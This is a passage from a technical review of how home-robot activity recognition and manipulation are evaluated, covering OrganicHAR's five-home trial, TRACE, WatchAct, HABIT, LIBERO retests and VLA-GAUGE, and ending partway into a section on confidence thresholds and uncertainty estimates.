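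Five of the ten students, chosen at random, also took part in the trials of unusual behaviour. They first washed their hands, ate with a fork and put on a jacket, five times each, so that the robot could learn their normal behaviour. They then repeated the activities, changing them in any way they liked. Some used soap without rinsing, looked at a phone with the fork in their hand, or got an arm stuck in a sleeve. A trial succeeded only if the robot named the right activity, classified it as atypical and told the person so.

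The robot succeeded in 52 of 60 trials, or 86.7%: 16 of 20 for washing hands, 17 of 20 for eating and 19 of 20 for the jacket. This is higher than the 80% for familiar activities, even though the robot had more to get right. But these trials involved only three very different activities, and the robot had just seen each person do them normally.

The 86.7% measures sensitivity. Robinson and colleagues don't report how often the robot called a normal performance atypical, so its specificity is unknown. The margin of error would be about nine points if the 60 trials were independent, but it is probably larger because the trials came from only five people.

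The mistakes were also deliberate. When a student decides to skip rinsing, the mistake may be clearer than when a person with dementia hesitates, starts again and eventually finishes. As with staged falls, only tests with the intended users can show how much this difference matters, and Robinson and colleagues plan to run them.

### What is still missing

Most of the recordings show one person at a time. ETRI-Activity3D has five activities for two people, such as shaking hands and hugging, but each of these clips still has a single label. If a visitor swallows a pill while the resident watches television, the robot has to assign each activity to the right person, which none of these tests measures.

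No children took part, and none of the papers describes tests with pets or in the dark. A home robot would encounter all three, and some of the most important events, such as a person getting out of bed confused, happen at night.

Activities not on a dataset's list are only slightly better covered. In the new room, four of the six methods that Robinson and colleagues tested never identified an unfamiliar activity as new. PovNet+ did so for 24.5% of the clips. It reached 80% in the robot trials, but that was after fine-tuning and on only three activities (flossing, setting the table and putting on a hat), a small sample of what people do at home.

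The recordings are also short. Each Smarthome participant was recorded for eight hours, which is not long enough to show how accuracy changes when people switch to winter clothes, move the sofa or start to walk differently because of an illness. The main results for each dataset come from a single apartment or house, so they do not show how much accuracy varies between occupied homes. Jang and colleagues later recorded activities from a robot's viewpoint in the homes of 30 older people, which could help to measure that variation.

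## One system in five occupied homes: OrganicHAR

To find out how much accuracy varies between homes, researchers have to install the same system in several of them. *OrganicHAR* (Patidar, Arakawa and colleagues, 2025) did this in five homes for seven days each, after a controlled test with 12 people in three other kitchens. Average accuracy was 79% in the controlled test and 74% in the homes, but the homes differed widely, with 95% in one and 60% in another.

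OrganicHAR recognises kitchen activities with a smartwatch and fixed sensors rather than a robot's camera. The fixed sensors are a radar, a laser scanner that measures distances in a horizontal plane, and a thermal camera with only 10 × 10 pixels. In the homes, Patidar and colleagues added a camera unit that outputs body joint positions and a coarse depth map, but no pictures. The system needs ordinary video only while it is learning.

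The results are still relevant to robots, which face the same differences in layout, lighting and habits between homes. OrganicHAR's task is easier in some ways, because its sensors stay in one place and it learns from recordings of the home where it will work. A robot with a model from a leaderboard has neither advantage, although its camera captures far more detail than a 10 × 10 thermal image.

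### How OrganicHAR chooses its labels

Most activity recognition systems start from a fixed list of labels. OrganicHAR draws up a new list for each home, so that it does not have to make distinctions its sensors cannot support. It does this in five steps:

1. It divides the sensor data into five-second windows, starting a new one every half second, and calculates features such as speed, position and temperature.
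2. It looks for key moments, which are either typical examples of a recurring pattern or sudden changes. To find the changes, it gives each window a score of −ln(p), where p is the probability density of that window under a model of the data so far. The more unexpected the window, the higher the score.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, describes the video of these key moments, which make up about a tenth of the footage. It names the action, the objects and the place, and the system discards descriptions with a stated confidence below 0.8.
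4. A language model merges descriptions that mean the same thing, such as "washing dish with sponge" and "scrubbing plate with sponge".
5. Standard classifiers learn to predict the resulting labels from the sensor data alone.

A setting called λ controls how fine the labels are. The system can merge two activities if their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0.4, most of what people do at the worktop becomes "counter activity". At 0.3, this splits into labels such as preparing food, cleaning the counter and opening cabinets. The choice had a large effect on the results of the controlled test, shown here for the full set of sensors:

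| λ | Labels | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Coarse | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | Medium | 78.8% | 70.6% |
| 0.2 | Fine | 73.2% | 55.6% |

An accuracy of 79% therefore means little without the list of labels used to measure it. It also can't be compared directly with a score on a dataset such as Toyota Smarthome, where every model must use the same 31 labels, however hard they are to tell apart.

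### Accuracy in each home

In the controlled test, people made tea, coffee, cereal and sandwiches in their own way, but they washed their hands before each task and clapped to mark where it began and ended. In the homes, they cooked, cleaned, snacked and socialised as usual. Patidar and colleagues used the medium labels and the full set of sensors, and checked 250 five-second segments from each home:

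| Home | Accuracy | Kitchen | Camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-1 | 95% | Compact galley | High, diagonal |
| Home-2 | 85% | Medium-sized, distinct zones | High, diagonal |
| Home-3 | 69% | Narrow galley | High |
| Home-4 | 63% | Spacious, several worktops | From the side |
| Home-5 | 60% | Everything along one wall | From the side |

These figures average 74.4%, only 4.4 points below the controlled test, but they span 35 points across the homes. With 250 segments, the margin of error at this level of accuracy is about six points, so chance could explain the order of Home-4 and Home-5 but not the gap between Home-1 and Home-5.

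Patidar and colleagues give camera position and lighting as partial explanations. In Home-4 and Home-5, the layout forced them to film from the side, so the vision-language model had a less complete view of what people were doing. Home-4 was also dim during most sessions. Both problems affect the video the system learns from, so its classifiers probably trained on worse labels. Even in the controlled test, only 87% of the discovered labels matched those of a human observer. A robot with a camera at worktop height would usually have a view more like Home-5's than Home-1's.

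These explanations don't account for Home-3, where accuracy was only 69% even though the camera was high up. The labels also differed between homes. All five homes had labels for cooking on the stove, using the fridge, working at the sink and preparing food, but Home-5 also had separate labels for preparing rice in a cooker, serving it and using the dishwasher, which gave the system more opportunities to make mistakes. Layout had already made a difference in the controlled test, where finer labels reduced accuracy more in an open kitchen with an island than in a compact one. Five homes that differ in so many ways are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

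Patidar and colleagues also compared three vision-language models on video from the controlled test, the part of the study closest to a robot's task. With medium labels, GPT-4.1 was right 83.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.4%. But Gemini gave a usable description of only 50% of the segments, against 92% for GPT-4.1 and 89% for Claude. If a missing description counts as an error, the scores become about 77%, 40% and 54%, and Gemini drops from second place to last. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but how missing answers are counted could also change a ranking of newer models.

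### What the average tells a buyer

OrganicHAR's average accuracy in real homes was 74%, so a buyer would expect about 26 errors in every 100 segments. The system made 40 in Home-5 and five in Home-1. No home had a result close to the average. Home-3 was the nearest, and its accuracy was more than five points lower.

The five-home mean is also a poor estimate of the average across homes. The standard deviation between the five homes is about 15 points, which gives the mean a 95% margin of error of roughly 19 points. If the next buyer's home comes from the same population as these five, there is a one-in-six chance that the system will perform worse there than in any of them.

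The buyer would learn more from the individual results and the conditions behind them, and could then check whether their home has a high place for the camera and a bright enough kitchen. A robot developer also needs the individual results. If accuracy were 74% in every home, the developer could decide once whether that was good enough for a given task. With a spread of 35 points, the same robot might be ready to work alone in one home but not in another, so the developer would need a way to test it in each.

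### Testing on the future

A short trial in the buyer's own kitchen seems like an obvious way to do this, but it could easily give the wrong answer. To produce the accuracies in the table, Patidar and colleagues held out one session at a time and trained on all the others, including those recorded later. They also ran a chronological test, in which the system learned only from the first few sessions in a home and had to label all the later ones. As the number of training sessions grew, accuracy changed as follows:

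| Home | Trained on all other sessions | Trained only on earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Home-1 | 95% | Between 64% and 79% |
| Home-2 | 85% | From 92% to 72% |
| Home-5 | 60% | From 28% to 86% |

In Home-3 and Home-4, accuracy went up and down, which Patidar and colleagues attribute to irregular routines.

The system in Home-1 never reached 95% accuracy that week. After one session, the system in Home-2 seemed reliable and the one in Home-5 did not, but by the end of the week the Home-5 system was doing better. Patidar and colleagues describe the Home-2 results as consistently high and see them as a sign of stable routines. However, accuracy there fell 20 points as the training data grew, which suggests that the later sessions differed from the earlier ones.

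The final scores are not very reliable because only one session remains to be labelled at the end of the test. Each home had six to eight sessions, and the five homes produced about 11 hours of data in total, so a session lasted roughly 20 minutes. The 86% in Home-5 could simply reflect one easy session, and it would take a longer deployment to tell whether the system had learned the household's habits.

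### Overlapping windows and mixed windows

Both of these tests are much stricter than splitting the windows at random. Neighbouring windows in OrganicHAR share 4.5 of their 5 seconds. If a researcher randomly put 80% of the windows into the training set, about 96% of the test windows would have at least one immediate neighbour in that set. A model could then score well by matching near-copies, a problem Geissler and colleagues warned about with body-worn sensors.

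*TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this leakage by holding out long, continuous stretches of time. For three of the homes it tests on, it holds out three separate 20-day blocks, one at a time, and trains on the remaining data. This keeps almost all near-copies of training data out of the test, but some of the training data still come from after the test period, so a model can learn about a change in the resident's habits before being tested on it.

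Another way to make a test too easy is to use only windows that contain a single activity. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastAct*, point out that most benchmarks for smart-home sensors do this, although continuous use produces many mixed windows, which contain two or more. They ask for the activity at the end of the window, and measure how much of the window belongs to it:

purity = events from the latest activity / all events in the window

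Suppose a resident has just left the television to start cooking, and only the last five of the window's 20 sensor events come from the kitchen. Purity is then 25%, and most of the events point to the wrong activity. Liu and colleagues' method first estimates whether a window is mixed. If it is, the method locates the last change of activity and masks the events before it.

On four public datasets, Liu and colleagues report that their method is competitive with or better than others on clean windows and substantially better on mixed ones. Their measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all activities, counting each equally. The larger gain on mixed windows suggests that methods designed for clean ones work poorly when the activity changes. This could be a serious weakness in a home robot, which often has to decide whether to move or offer help when somebody changes activity, such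 as by getting up from a chair.

### TRACE in six homes and a studio flat

TRACE also shows how much results can differ between homes, this time with motion detectors, door contacts and similar sensors. It starts with the output of an ordinary recognition model. A large language model then revises the labels, taking into account the time of day, what the resident has just been doing and their usual routine. Shi and colleagues compared TRACE with three other methods on public recordings from six homes. The table gives the accuracy of TRACE and of DeepCASAS, a neural network that processes sequences of sensor events, when each method learned from the same home in which it was tested:

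| Home | DeepCASAS | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Aruba | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| Milan | 15.7% | 54.0% |
| Kyoto7 | 19.3% | 42.8% |
| Orange4Home | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| UCI-ADL, Home A | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| UCI-ADL, Home B | 95.2% | 96.3% |

A leaderboard based only on Aruba would have ranked TRACE third of four methods, but TRACE came first in each of the other five homes. Its lead was tiny in some of those homes and 38 points in Milan. A developer who tested in several easy homes would have had little reason to prefer TRACE and would have discovered the difference only after installing a system in a home like Milan.

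The low scores in Milan depend partly on how Shi and colleagues count errors. They measure the share of time that is labeled correctly, whereas many studies count windows. Cooking sets off many sensors and fills many windows, while a night's sleep may fill only a few. A method that misses sleep therefore loses a large part of a time-based score, and Shi and colleagues identify sleep and other long, quiet activities as a main difficulty in Milan. Counting time makes sense for a diary of someone's day, but a robot that helps with meals needs to recognize cooking correctly, even though cooking takes up much less of the day than sleep.

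Shi and colleagues then tested TRACE in a studio flat with 24 sensors. Two people affiliated with the research team lived there for about a day each, wearing a wristband. TRACE received no training data from the flat, but the participants described their routines in a questionnaire. Its weighted F1, in which longer activities count for more, was 80.2%, while its macro F1 was 58.9%. TRACE scored 98% for sleeping and 93% for relaxing, but 39% for eating and 36% for cooking. ADL-LLM, another method based on a language model, had a weighted F1 of 31% but scored 52% for cooking. Two days contain too few meals to show which method is better in the kitchen, but a developer who looked only at the weighted scores would miss ADL-LLM's higher score for cooking.

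The routines helped most where the sensor readings were ambiguous. The flat had only one table, and the sensors could not show whether somebody sitting there was eating or working. Without the participants' descriptions, the F1 score fell to 16% for eating and to zero for working. A robot could often tell the two apart by looking for a plate or a laptop. It could also notice when somebody departed from their routine, which is when a system that relies on the routine is most likely to be wrong.

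TRACE analyses its data in ten-minute blocks and takes about 30 seconds to process each one. That delay doesn't matter for a daily record, but a robot about to hand somebody a cup can't wait that long. Accuracy calculated from recordings doesn't reflect the delay. EvAAL, an early competition for assisted-living technology, scored activity recognition systems live in a laboratory flat in Valencia in 2012 and 2013. Its criteria were accuracy, recognition delay, installation effort, acceptability to users and how well each system worked with others. An actor performed the activities for every team in the same flat, which made the comparison fair but removed the differences between homes that affected OrganicHAR so much.

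## Acting on what was seen: WatchAct, LIBERO and trials in unfamiliar homes

Nearly all the tests described so far end when a model outputs a label. A home robot also has to act, and if it misunderstands what a person did, it may move the wrong object or reach across someone's arm. It can also understand the scene correctly and still drop a cup. Researchers who work on robot arms have begun to measure errors in understanding separately from errors in handling objects. They have also retested LIBERO, a popular object-handling leaderboard on which several models score above 95%.

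### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Suppose a man takes some boxes out of a medicine drawer, swallows a pill and asks the robot to put everything back where it came from. The robot must have recognised which boxes he moved and where they had been. It must then plan how to return them and carry out the plan with its arm. Suppose it forms the right plan for 60 of 100 such requests. In a separate test, engineers give it the right plan for all 100, and the arm completes 50.

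Multiplying the two rates gives 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%. But the exact formula is:

share of requests completed = share with a right plan × share of those that the arm completes

The arm's 50% is its success rate on all the requests, whereas the formula needs its rate on the ones the robot planned correctly. The two rates are equal only if the stages are independent, meaning that a right plan makes the arm neither more nor less likely to succeed. In a home, the same clutter that hides a box from the camera also gets in the way of the gripper. Suppose half the requests involve a single box on a clear table and the other half involve several boxes behind a kettle:

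| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Robot forms the right plan | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Arm succeeds when given the right plan | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both stages succeed | 45 | 1 | 46 |

The two overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but the robot now completes 46% of the requests instead of 30%. The example still treats the stages as independent within each column. If the arm instead did worst on the requests that were easiest to plan, the result could be as low as 10%. A developer therefore can't work out how often the whole robot will succeed from component scores alone.

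They also don't show what happens in the other cases. If the stages are independent and the arm carries out wrong plans as reliably as right ones, then of 100 attempts, the robot completes the right action in 30, completes a wrong action in 20, and fails partway in the other 50. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time would raise the right actions to 54, but also the wrong ones to 36. When a robot is putting medicine away, completing the wrong action may be worse than dropping the box, because nobody notices the mistake.

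### WatchAct: planning, execution and both together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WatchAct*, measured each stage and the stages combined on the same tasks. They filmed 3,000 videos of people handling objects on a table, averaging 24 seconds each, and paired every video with an instruction and a matching scene in a simulator. In one video, a person takes several objects out of a basket, and the robot has to put them back. In another, a person shakes one box vigorously and picks up another gently, and the robot has to move the one that was shaken.

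In the planning test, a vision-language model watches the video and writes a list of steps using four commands: pick, place, open and close. Software checks whether the steps would produce the right result, with no robot involved. In the execution test, a simulated arm receives the correct steps and must carry them out. In the combined test, the arm receives the steps the model wrote.

The best arm controller was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its results were:

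| Source of the plan | Right plans | Tasks completed by π0.5 | Product of the two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans supplied | 100% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.8% | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

With both planners, the combination succeeded about twice as often as multiplying the two stages' success rates would predict, so the stages are not independent. If π0.5 succeeded only when the plan was right, it completed about 44% of the tasks that Gemini planned correctly (16.3 ÷ 36.8), against 21.5% of all tasks. Tasks that were easier to plan must also have been easier to carry out.

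The number of steps probably explains much of this. As the correct plan grew from two steps to six, GPT-5.4's planning success fell from 36.7% to 7.2%, and π0.5's success when given correct plans fell from 37.3% to zero. Most of the successes came from short tasks, but putting away a whole bag of shopping would take many more than six steps.

### What the planners got wrong

Four people who wrote plans from the same videos got 97.1% right, so the instructions were clear enough for humans. The planners' results varied widely between types of task:

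| What the robot had to work out | People | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the person handled in a particular way | 100% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| How often something happened | 93.3% | 36.9% | 24.4% |
| What changed in the scene | 100% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| What happened at a described moment | 100% | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| What a gesture meant | 93.3% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Where the objects had been before | 100% | 31.2% | 36.9% |
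| Which part of a task was unfinished | 96.7% | 52.4% | 43.5% |

The first row is the closest to ordinary activity recognition, but a model that scored low there might still have recognised the shaking and then named the wrong basket. Spatial language caused many errors of this kind. When Li and colleagues described positions from the person's side of the table instead of the camera's, GPT-5.4's success fell by 19.5 points in one camera view and 11 in another. A robot facing somebody across a table has to convert between the two viewpoints every time the person says "on my left", and a perfect activity label would not help it do that.

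The models received only one frame per second, which could hide quick movements. Increasing the rate to four raised GPT-5.4's score only from 31.5% to 34.5%, and increasing it to eight didn't help further.

Execution limited performance more than planning did. Even with correct plans, π0.5 failed at nearly four tasks in five. It sometimes picked up the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place, although the command named both. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to strong biases in the training data, which lead a controller to rely on how a scene looks instead of following the instruction. The test procedure may also have caused some failures, because the software moved on to the next command after a fixed time, often when the arm was badly placed to begin it.

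Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a real arm, on ten tasks with five attempts each. After training on 340 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 44% of attempts at familiar tasks when given correct plans and 24% when given GPT-5.4's plans. On tasks with new objects or instructions, it succeeded in two of 25 attempts (8%) with correct plans and one of 25 (4%) with GPT-5.4's. Overall, the planner and arm together succeeded in 14% of attempts. The paper's abstract names Gemini-3.1-Pro as the planner for this result, but the results table lists GPT-5.4.

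The people in the videos followed a filming guide, so their actions were purposeful and clearly separated. Someone tidying up while talking on the phone would probably be harder to follow. WatchAct is useful to robot developers mainly because it shows which stage to improve. Perfect planning would have raised success in simulation only from 16.3% to 21.5%, while a perfect arm would have raised it to 36.8%.

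### HABIT: the same robot with different people

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses when they changed the people around a robot. They recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which an operator controlled two robot arms while another person worked at the same table. They trained π0.5 separately on each of six tasks, with about 200 demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot sorts cans while the person sorts bottles into the same bins. In another, it lifts the dishes off a tray so the person can lay a napkin underneath, and in a third, it puts bread into the container the person points to.

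A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the objects correctly, responded to the person at the right moment and touched neither the person nor anything they were holding. Each result in this table comes from 20 trials per task:

| Change | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clothing colours | All six | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| New people with different builds | All six | 75.8% | 64.2% |
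| New background | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |
| New background | Storing bread | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |

These are mainly changes in how people look. The drop of about 11 points for new clothing has a margin of error about as large, so the true loss could be close to zero or about twice the measured one. Failures rose from about one trial in four to more than one in three, which a robot's owner would notice, though Song and colleagues call the losses modest.

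Most of the additional failures were in handling objects, while the robot continued to avoid people and keep pace with them. A purple shirt may have affected how the robot handled objects because π0.5 turns images directly into movements, without an intermediate label, so an unfamiliar image can disturb the movement itself. Pointing was an exception. With people of unfamiliar build, the robot more often misread the gesture and went to the wrong target. Faces seem to have mattered little. When Song and colleagues retrained the robot on videos with blurred faces, no task's result changed by more than one trial.

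There is less evidence about changes in what people do. The robot waited for gestures that came up to four minutes after the instruction, although the longest delay in its training data was 30 seconds. When two people sorted waste beside it, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts over space. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which the robot had never encountered in training.

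This patience came from how the researchers collected the data. In an early version, people pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot began to move before it had seen the gesture. Varying the delay solved the problem. When operators only stopped the arms as a person approached, the trained robot often hit people, so the researchers told the operators to pull the arms back, and the robot learned to retreat. If no gesture came, a robot trained only on these demonstrations of storing bread would keep waiting. Adding demonstrations recorded without a person fixed this and improved its results with a person present.

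All the recordings come from one workspace and about ten people. Song and colleagues caution that the test with a new background left the tabletop unchanged, so it measures sensitivity to the background's appearance and doesn't show that the robot could work somewhere else. HABIT and WatchAct both used π0.5, but comparing them requires the same caution. In WatchAct's simulator, π0.5's success rate with correct plans was 47.1% in scenes that resembled its training data and 10.6% with new objects and instructions, while HABIT kept the objects, table and task the same. A robot may cope far better with a visitor in unfamiliar clothes than with an unfamiliar kitchen.

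### LIBERO: a saturated leaderboard

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. No person appears in the scenes. Developers usually train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks with the objects starting in slightly different places.

Scores on LIBERO have risen quickly. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that an improved training recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, raised the average score of the OpenVLA model from 76.5% to 97.1%. Another model, SimpleVLA-RL, has a reported score of 99.1%. Scores this close to 100% can hardly separate good models from each other, and they could mean either that the models have learned to handle objects or that they have learned these particular scenes.

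Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LIBERO-Plus* by changing one aspect of the scenes at a time, such as the layout of the objects, the camera's position, the lighting or the arm's starting position. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to the camera and the starting position were among the most damaging. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore it altogether.

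*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0%. Some made the same grasping movement even when the target had been swapped for an unrelated object or the instruction was meaningless. They had apparently memorised a movement for each scene, a shortcut similar to that of the video networks that labelled Kinetics clips correctly with the people greyed out.

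The camera-position result matters most for homes, because a moving robot's viewpoint keeps changing. The video classifiers in Kinetics400-P also lost accuracy when researchers altered the picture, but few lost as large a share of their accuracy.

### What VLA-GAUGE adds

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO are variations on LIBERO's own tasks. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, built 270 new simulated scenarios and ran 12 models on them without further training, 50 times per scenario. Some scenarios follow the same rules as LIBERO's tasks, with similar layouts and wording. Others contain kinds of objects, layouts or instructions that LIBERO doesn't cover. The table gives success rates for five of the models and the average of all 12:

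| Model | Scenarios similar to LIBERO | Scenarios unlike LIBERO | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 45.5% | 57.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2% | 14.8% | 33.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.3% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| UniVLA | 37.2% | 5.0% | 23.6% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3% | 0.9% | 8.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 32.9% | 7.2% | 22.3% |

SimpleVLA-RL's reported LIBERO score implies a failure rate of 0.9%, about a third of OpenVLA-OFT's 2.9%. On VLA-GAUGE, however, SimpleVLA-RL succeeded only a third as often as OpenVLA-OFT. A developer who chose between them by LIBERO score would have picked the model that did worse in new scenarios. The reversal is large, but two models can't show how often this happens.

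The harder tests agree better with each other. π0.5 was far ahead of the other 11 models on VLA-GAUGE and also far ahead in WatchAct's execution test. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA completed only 1.1% and 0.6% of WatchAct's tasks with correct plans. These two scores may be somewhat unfair, because Li and colleagues used versions trained on only one part of LIBERO, while their version of π0.5 was trained on four. Still, a leaderboard with difficult, varied tasks might be a better guide for choosing a controller than one where every leading model scores above 95%.

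The low scores on VLA-GAUGE have several causes. Spatial reasoning was the weakest of six abilities, averaging 13.0%, and was poor even in scenarios similar to LIBERO. In unfamiliar scenarios that combined several subgoals, nine of the 12 models never succeeded. The time limit may also have lowered scores. Xiao and colleagues allowed only 10% more steps than people needed on average, so a robot that would have finished later counts as a failure. That limit is sensible for a factory, but many people would accept a slower robot at home.

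Xiao and colleagues also changed the conditions one at a time for the two best models. They report the share of normal performance that remained, where 100 means no loss:

| Change | Performance remaining, average of two models |
|---|---|
| Arm's starting position | 13.6 to 89.0 |
| Errors added to the arm's movements | 30.4 to 90.9 |
| Picture shifted sideways or vertically | 64.2 to 102.5 |
| Diffuse lighting | 91.7 to 102.7 |

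The ranges cover mild to severe settings. Lighting of this kind had little effect, but the wrong starting position could cause the robot to fail a task. A robot that drives up to a table will rarely stop with its arm in exactly the position it had in training.

Several things usually change at once in a home, so Xiao and colleagues also tested combinations of changes. On average, the 12 models kept 16.5% of their normal performance when two changes affected only the arm's position and movements. They kept 8.5% when four changes affected the arm and the spatial layout, and 2.9% when eight changes also affected the picture. The researchers deliberately selected combinations that badly reduced the performance of the two best models, so these percentages don't predict performance in a typical home.

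No model came first in all three combinations, which Xiao and colleagues take as a reason to test several. But their score measures only the share of its normal performance that a model keeps, so, like the relative robustness scores for video classifiers, it doesn't show how good the model was to begin with. GR00T 1.5 kept the largest share under the hardest combination, 7.7% against 4.9% for π0.5. Multiplying these shares by the models' normal success rates suggests that GR00T completed about 1% of the tasks and π0.5 nearly 3%. By this rough calculation, π0.5 led in all three combinations, although neither model would be useful in the hardest one.

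More suitable training data can fix much of this. Xiao and colleagues took scenarios in which all 12 models had failed, trained π0.5 on some of them and their variations, and tested it on the rest. Its success rose by 72.4 points. The test had only six scenarios, all from the same collection as the training scenarios, so the gain would probably be smaller in a new home. In a separate experiment on one combination of changes, training on combined changes raised the score by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which changes one thing at a time, raised it by only 10.9, even though that dataset contained more successful demonstrations. A developer who wants a robot to cope with a dim, cluttered kitchen may therefore need recordings that are both dim and cluttered.

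### From simulators to real rooms

All of these LIBERO retests took place in simulation. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that simulators often overestimate how well robots perform in the real world because they don't reproduce its physical complexity. Their alternative is a real robot arm that any laboratory can assemble for about $1,050, with ten tasks such as folding a towel, wiping a whiteboard and pouring pepper.

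To make results comparable between laboratories, Huang and colleagues put the objects inside a photographer's light box with fixed lighting. Software overlays a reference image on the live video so that users can place the camera and every object in the same positions. However, this setup removes the variation in light, viewpoint and layout that greatly reduced performance in the other tests. Some of the 90 test scenes contain new colours or numbers of objects, or ask for a different number of repetitions, but a robot could pass all 90 without ever having worked outside the box.

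Trials in homes are less controlled but more varied. In September 2026, Figure, a humanoid robot company, reported that its robot completed 56% of tasks from start to finish in 30 homes it had not seen before. Without the company's pretraining data, the robot completed 9%. Both results are the company's own, so they deserve more caution than results from a test that other researchers can repeat.

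The large benefit from pretraining is plausible. Kadam and Parsa describe experiments in which the developers of π0.5 left out one kind of training data at a time. Data from other robots and other environments was important for success in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. But the comparison with 9% is little help in judging Figure's robot against other companies' robots, because it compares two versions of the same system.

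Counting only complete tasks is strict but useful, because someone who asks a robot to clear the table wants the whole table cleared. Partial credit can make a robot look much better. In WatchAct's trials with a real arm, GPT-5.4 and π0.5 completed 28% of the individual steps in unfamiliar tasks but only 4% of the tasks.

The 56% is still hard to interpret without the results behind it. One attempt in each of 30 homes could give 53% or 57%, but not 56%, so the robot probably made more than one attempt in at least some homes. The variation between homes matters even more. If success rates varied as much between homes as OrganicHAR's accuracy did between five kitchens, most homes would have had rates between 26% and 86%.

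The 56% success rate also doesn't separate failures of perception from failures of movement. A robot that can't find the cup needs different improvements from one that finds it and drops it, and only a separate test of each stage, like the one in WatchAct, would show which problem is more common. At 56%, a robot that attempts five tasks a day would fail at about two of them, and a success rate, like top-1 accuracy, doesn't show whether those failures were harmless. Song and colleagues' rule partly accounts for harm by counting any trial with a collision as a failure, but it treats a dropped can and a blow to somebody's hand the same.

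## Deciding at run time whether to act: uncertainty estimates, conformal prediction and asking a person

A robot can avoid some harmful mistakes by looking again, asking somebody or doing nothing when it is unsure. This only helps if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, which accuracy does not measure. These three invented models each label 80 of 100 clips correctly, so they would tie on a leaderboard:

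| Model | 80 of the clips | Other 20 clips | Calibration error | Error rate if it answers only the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% confident, 64 right | 80% confident, 16 right | 0 | 20% |
| B | 95% confident, 76 right | 20% confident, 4 right | 0 | 5% |
| C | 99% confident, 76 right | 90% confident, 4 right | 17 points | 5% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To calculate it, a researcher groups the clips by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

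calibration error = Σ (clips in group / all clips) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

For model C, this is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 70, or about 17 percentage points. Model A has no calibration error, but it is useless for deciding when to act because its confidence never changes.

The last column shows this weakness. It gives one point on a curve that plots the error rate against the share of clips answered, with the least confident clips removed first. When the share answered falls from 100% to 80%, the error rate falls from 20% to 5% for B and C but stays at 20% for A. A developer could correct C's confidences by changing 99% to 95% and 90% to 20%, but no such change would help A. Without the correction to C, a robot that acts whenever its confidence exceeds 85% would act on all 20 of C's mistakes but only four of B's.

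Many real models have C's problem. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* that a neural network's usual confidence scores are often too high, even for wrong answers and for data unlike its training data.

### The confidence at which acting is worthwhile

How confident a robot should be before it acts depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that somebody needs help, W the cost of acting when nobody does, and M the cost of doing nothing when somebody does. Acting then costs (1 − p) × W on average, and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

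p > W / (W + M)

If missing a fall is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call to a relative, the robot should call when the estimated probability of a fall is above 1/51, or about 2%. If handing over a hot drink at the wrong moment is 20 times as bad as failing to offer it, the robot should wait until the estimated probability that the person is ready is above 20/21, or about 95%. The same model can therefore be good enough for one task and not for the other. The developer and the household have to judge how bad each mistake is, since this can't be determined from a test set.

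The robot's third option is to ask the person. If a question has a loss of 0.05 and always gets a true answer, asking has a lower expected loss than calling when p is below 95%, and a lower expected loss than doing nothing when p is above 0.1%, so the robot should ask when p is between these limits.

The formula uses the probability in this home, which can be far from the model's stated confidence. In the CMDFall test set, roughly one segment in eight shows a fall, so the odds of a fall before the model sees a segment are 1 to 7. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on that test set and gives a segment 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The evidence in the segment has then multiplied the odds by 63. In a home with one fall per 30,000 segments, the same evidence gives odds of about 63 to 30,000, or p ≈ 0.2%. At that probability the robot should only go and ask, but if it used the 90%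 it would call a relative.

### Three ways to detect unfamiliar data

This correction assumes that falls look the same at home and are merely rarer. When the data themselves have changed, the robot needs some way to notice. Balditsyn and colleagues compared three methods on activity recognition with phones and watches:

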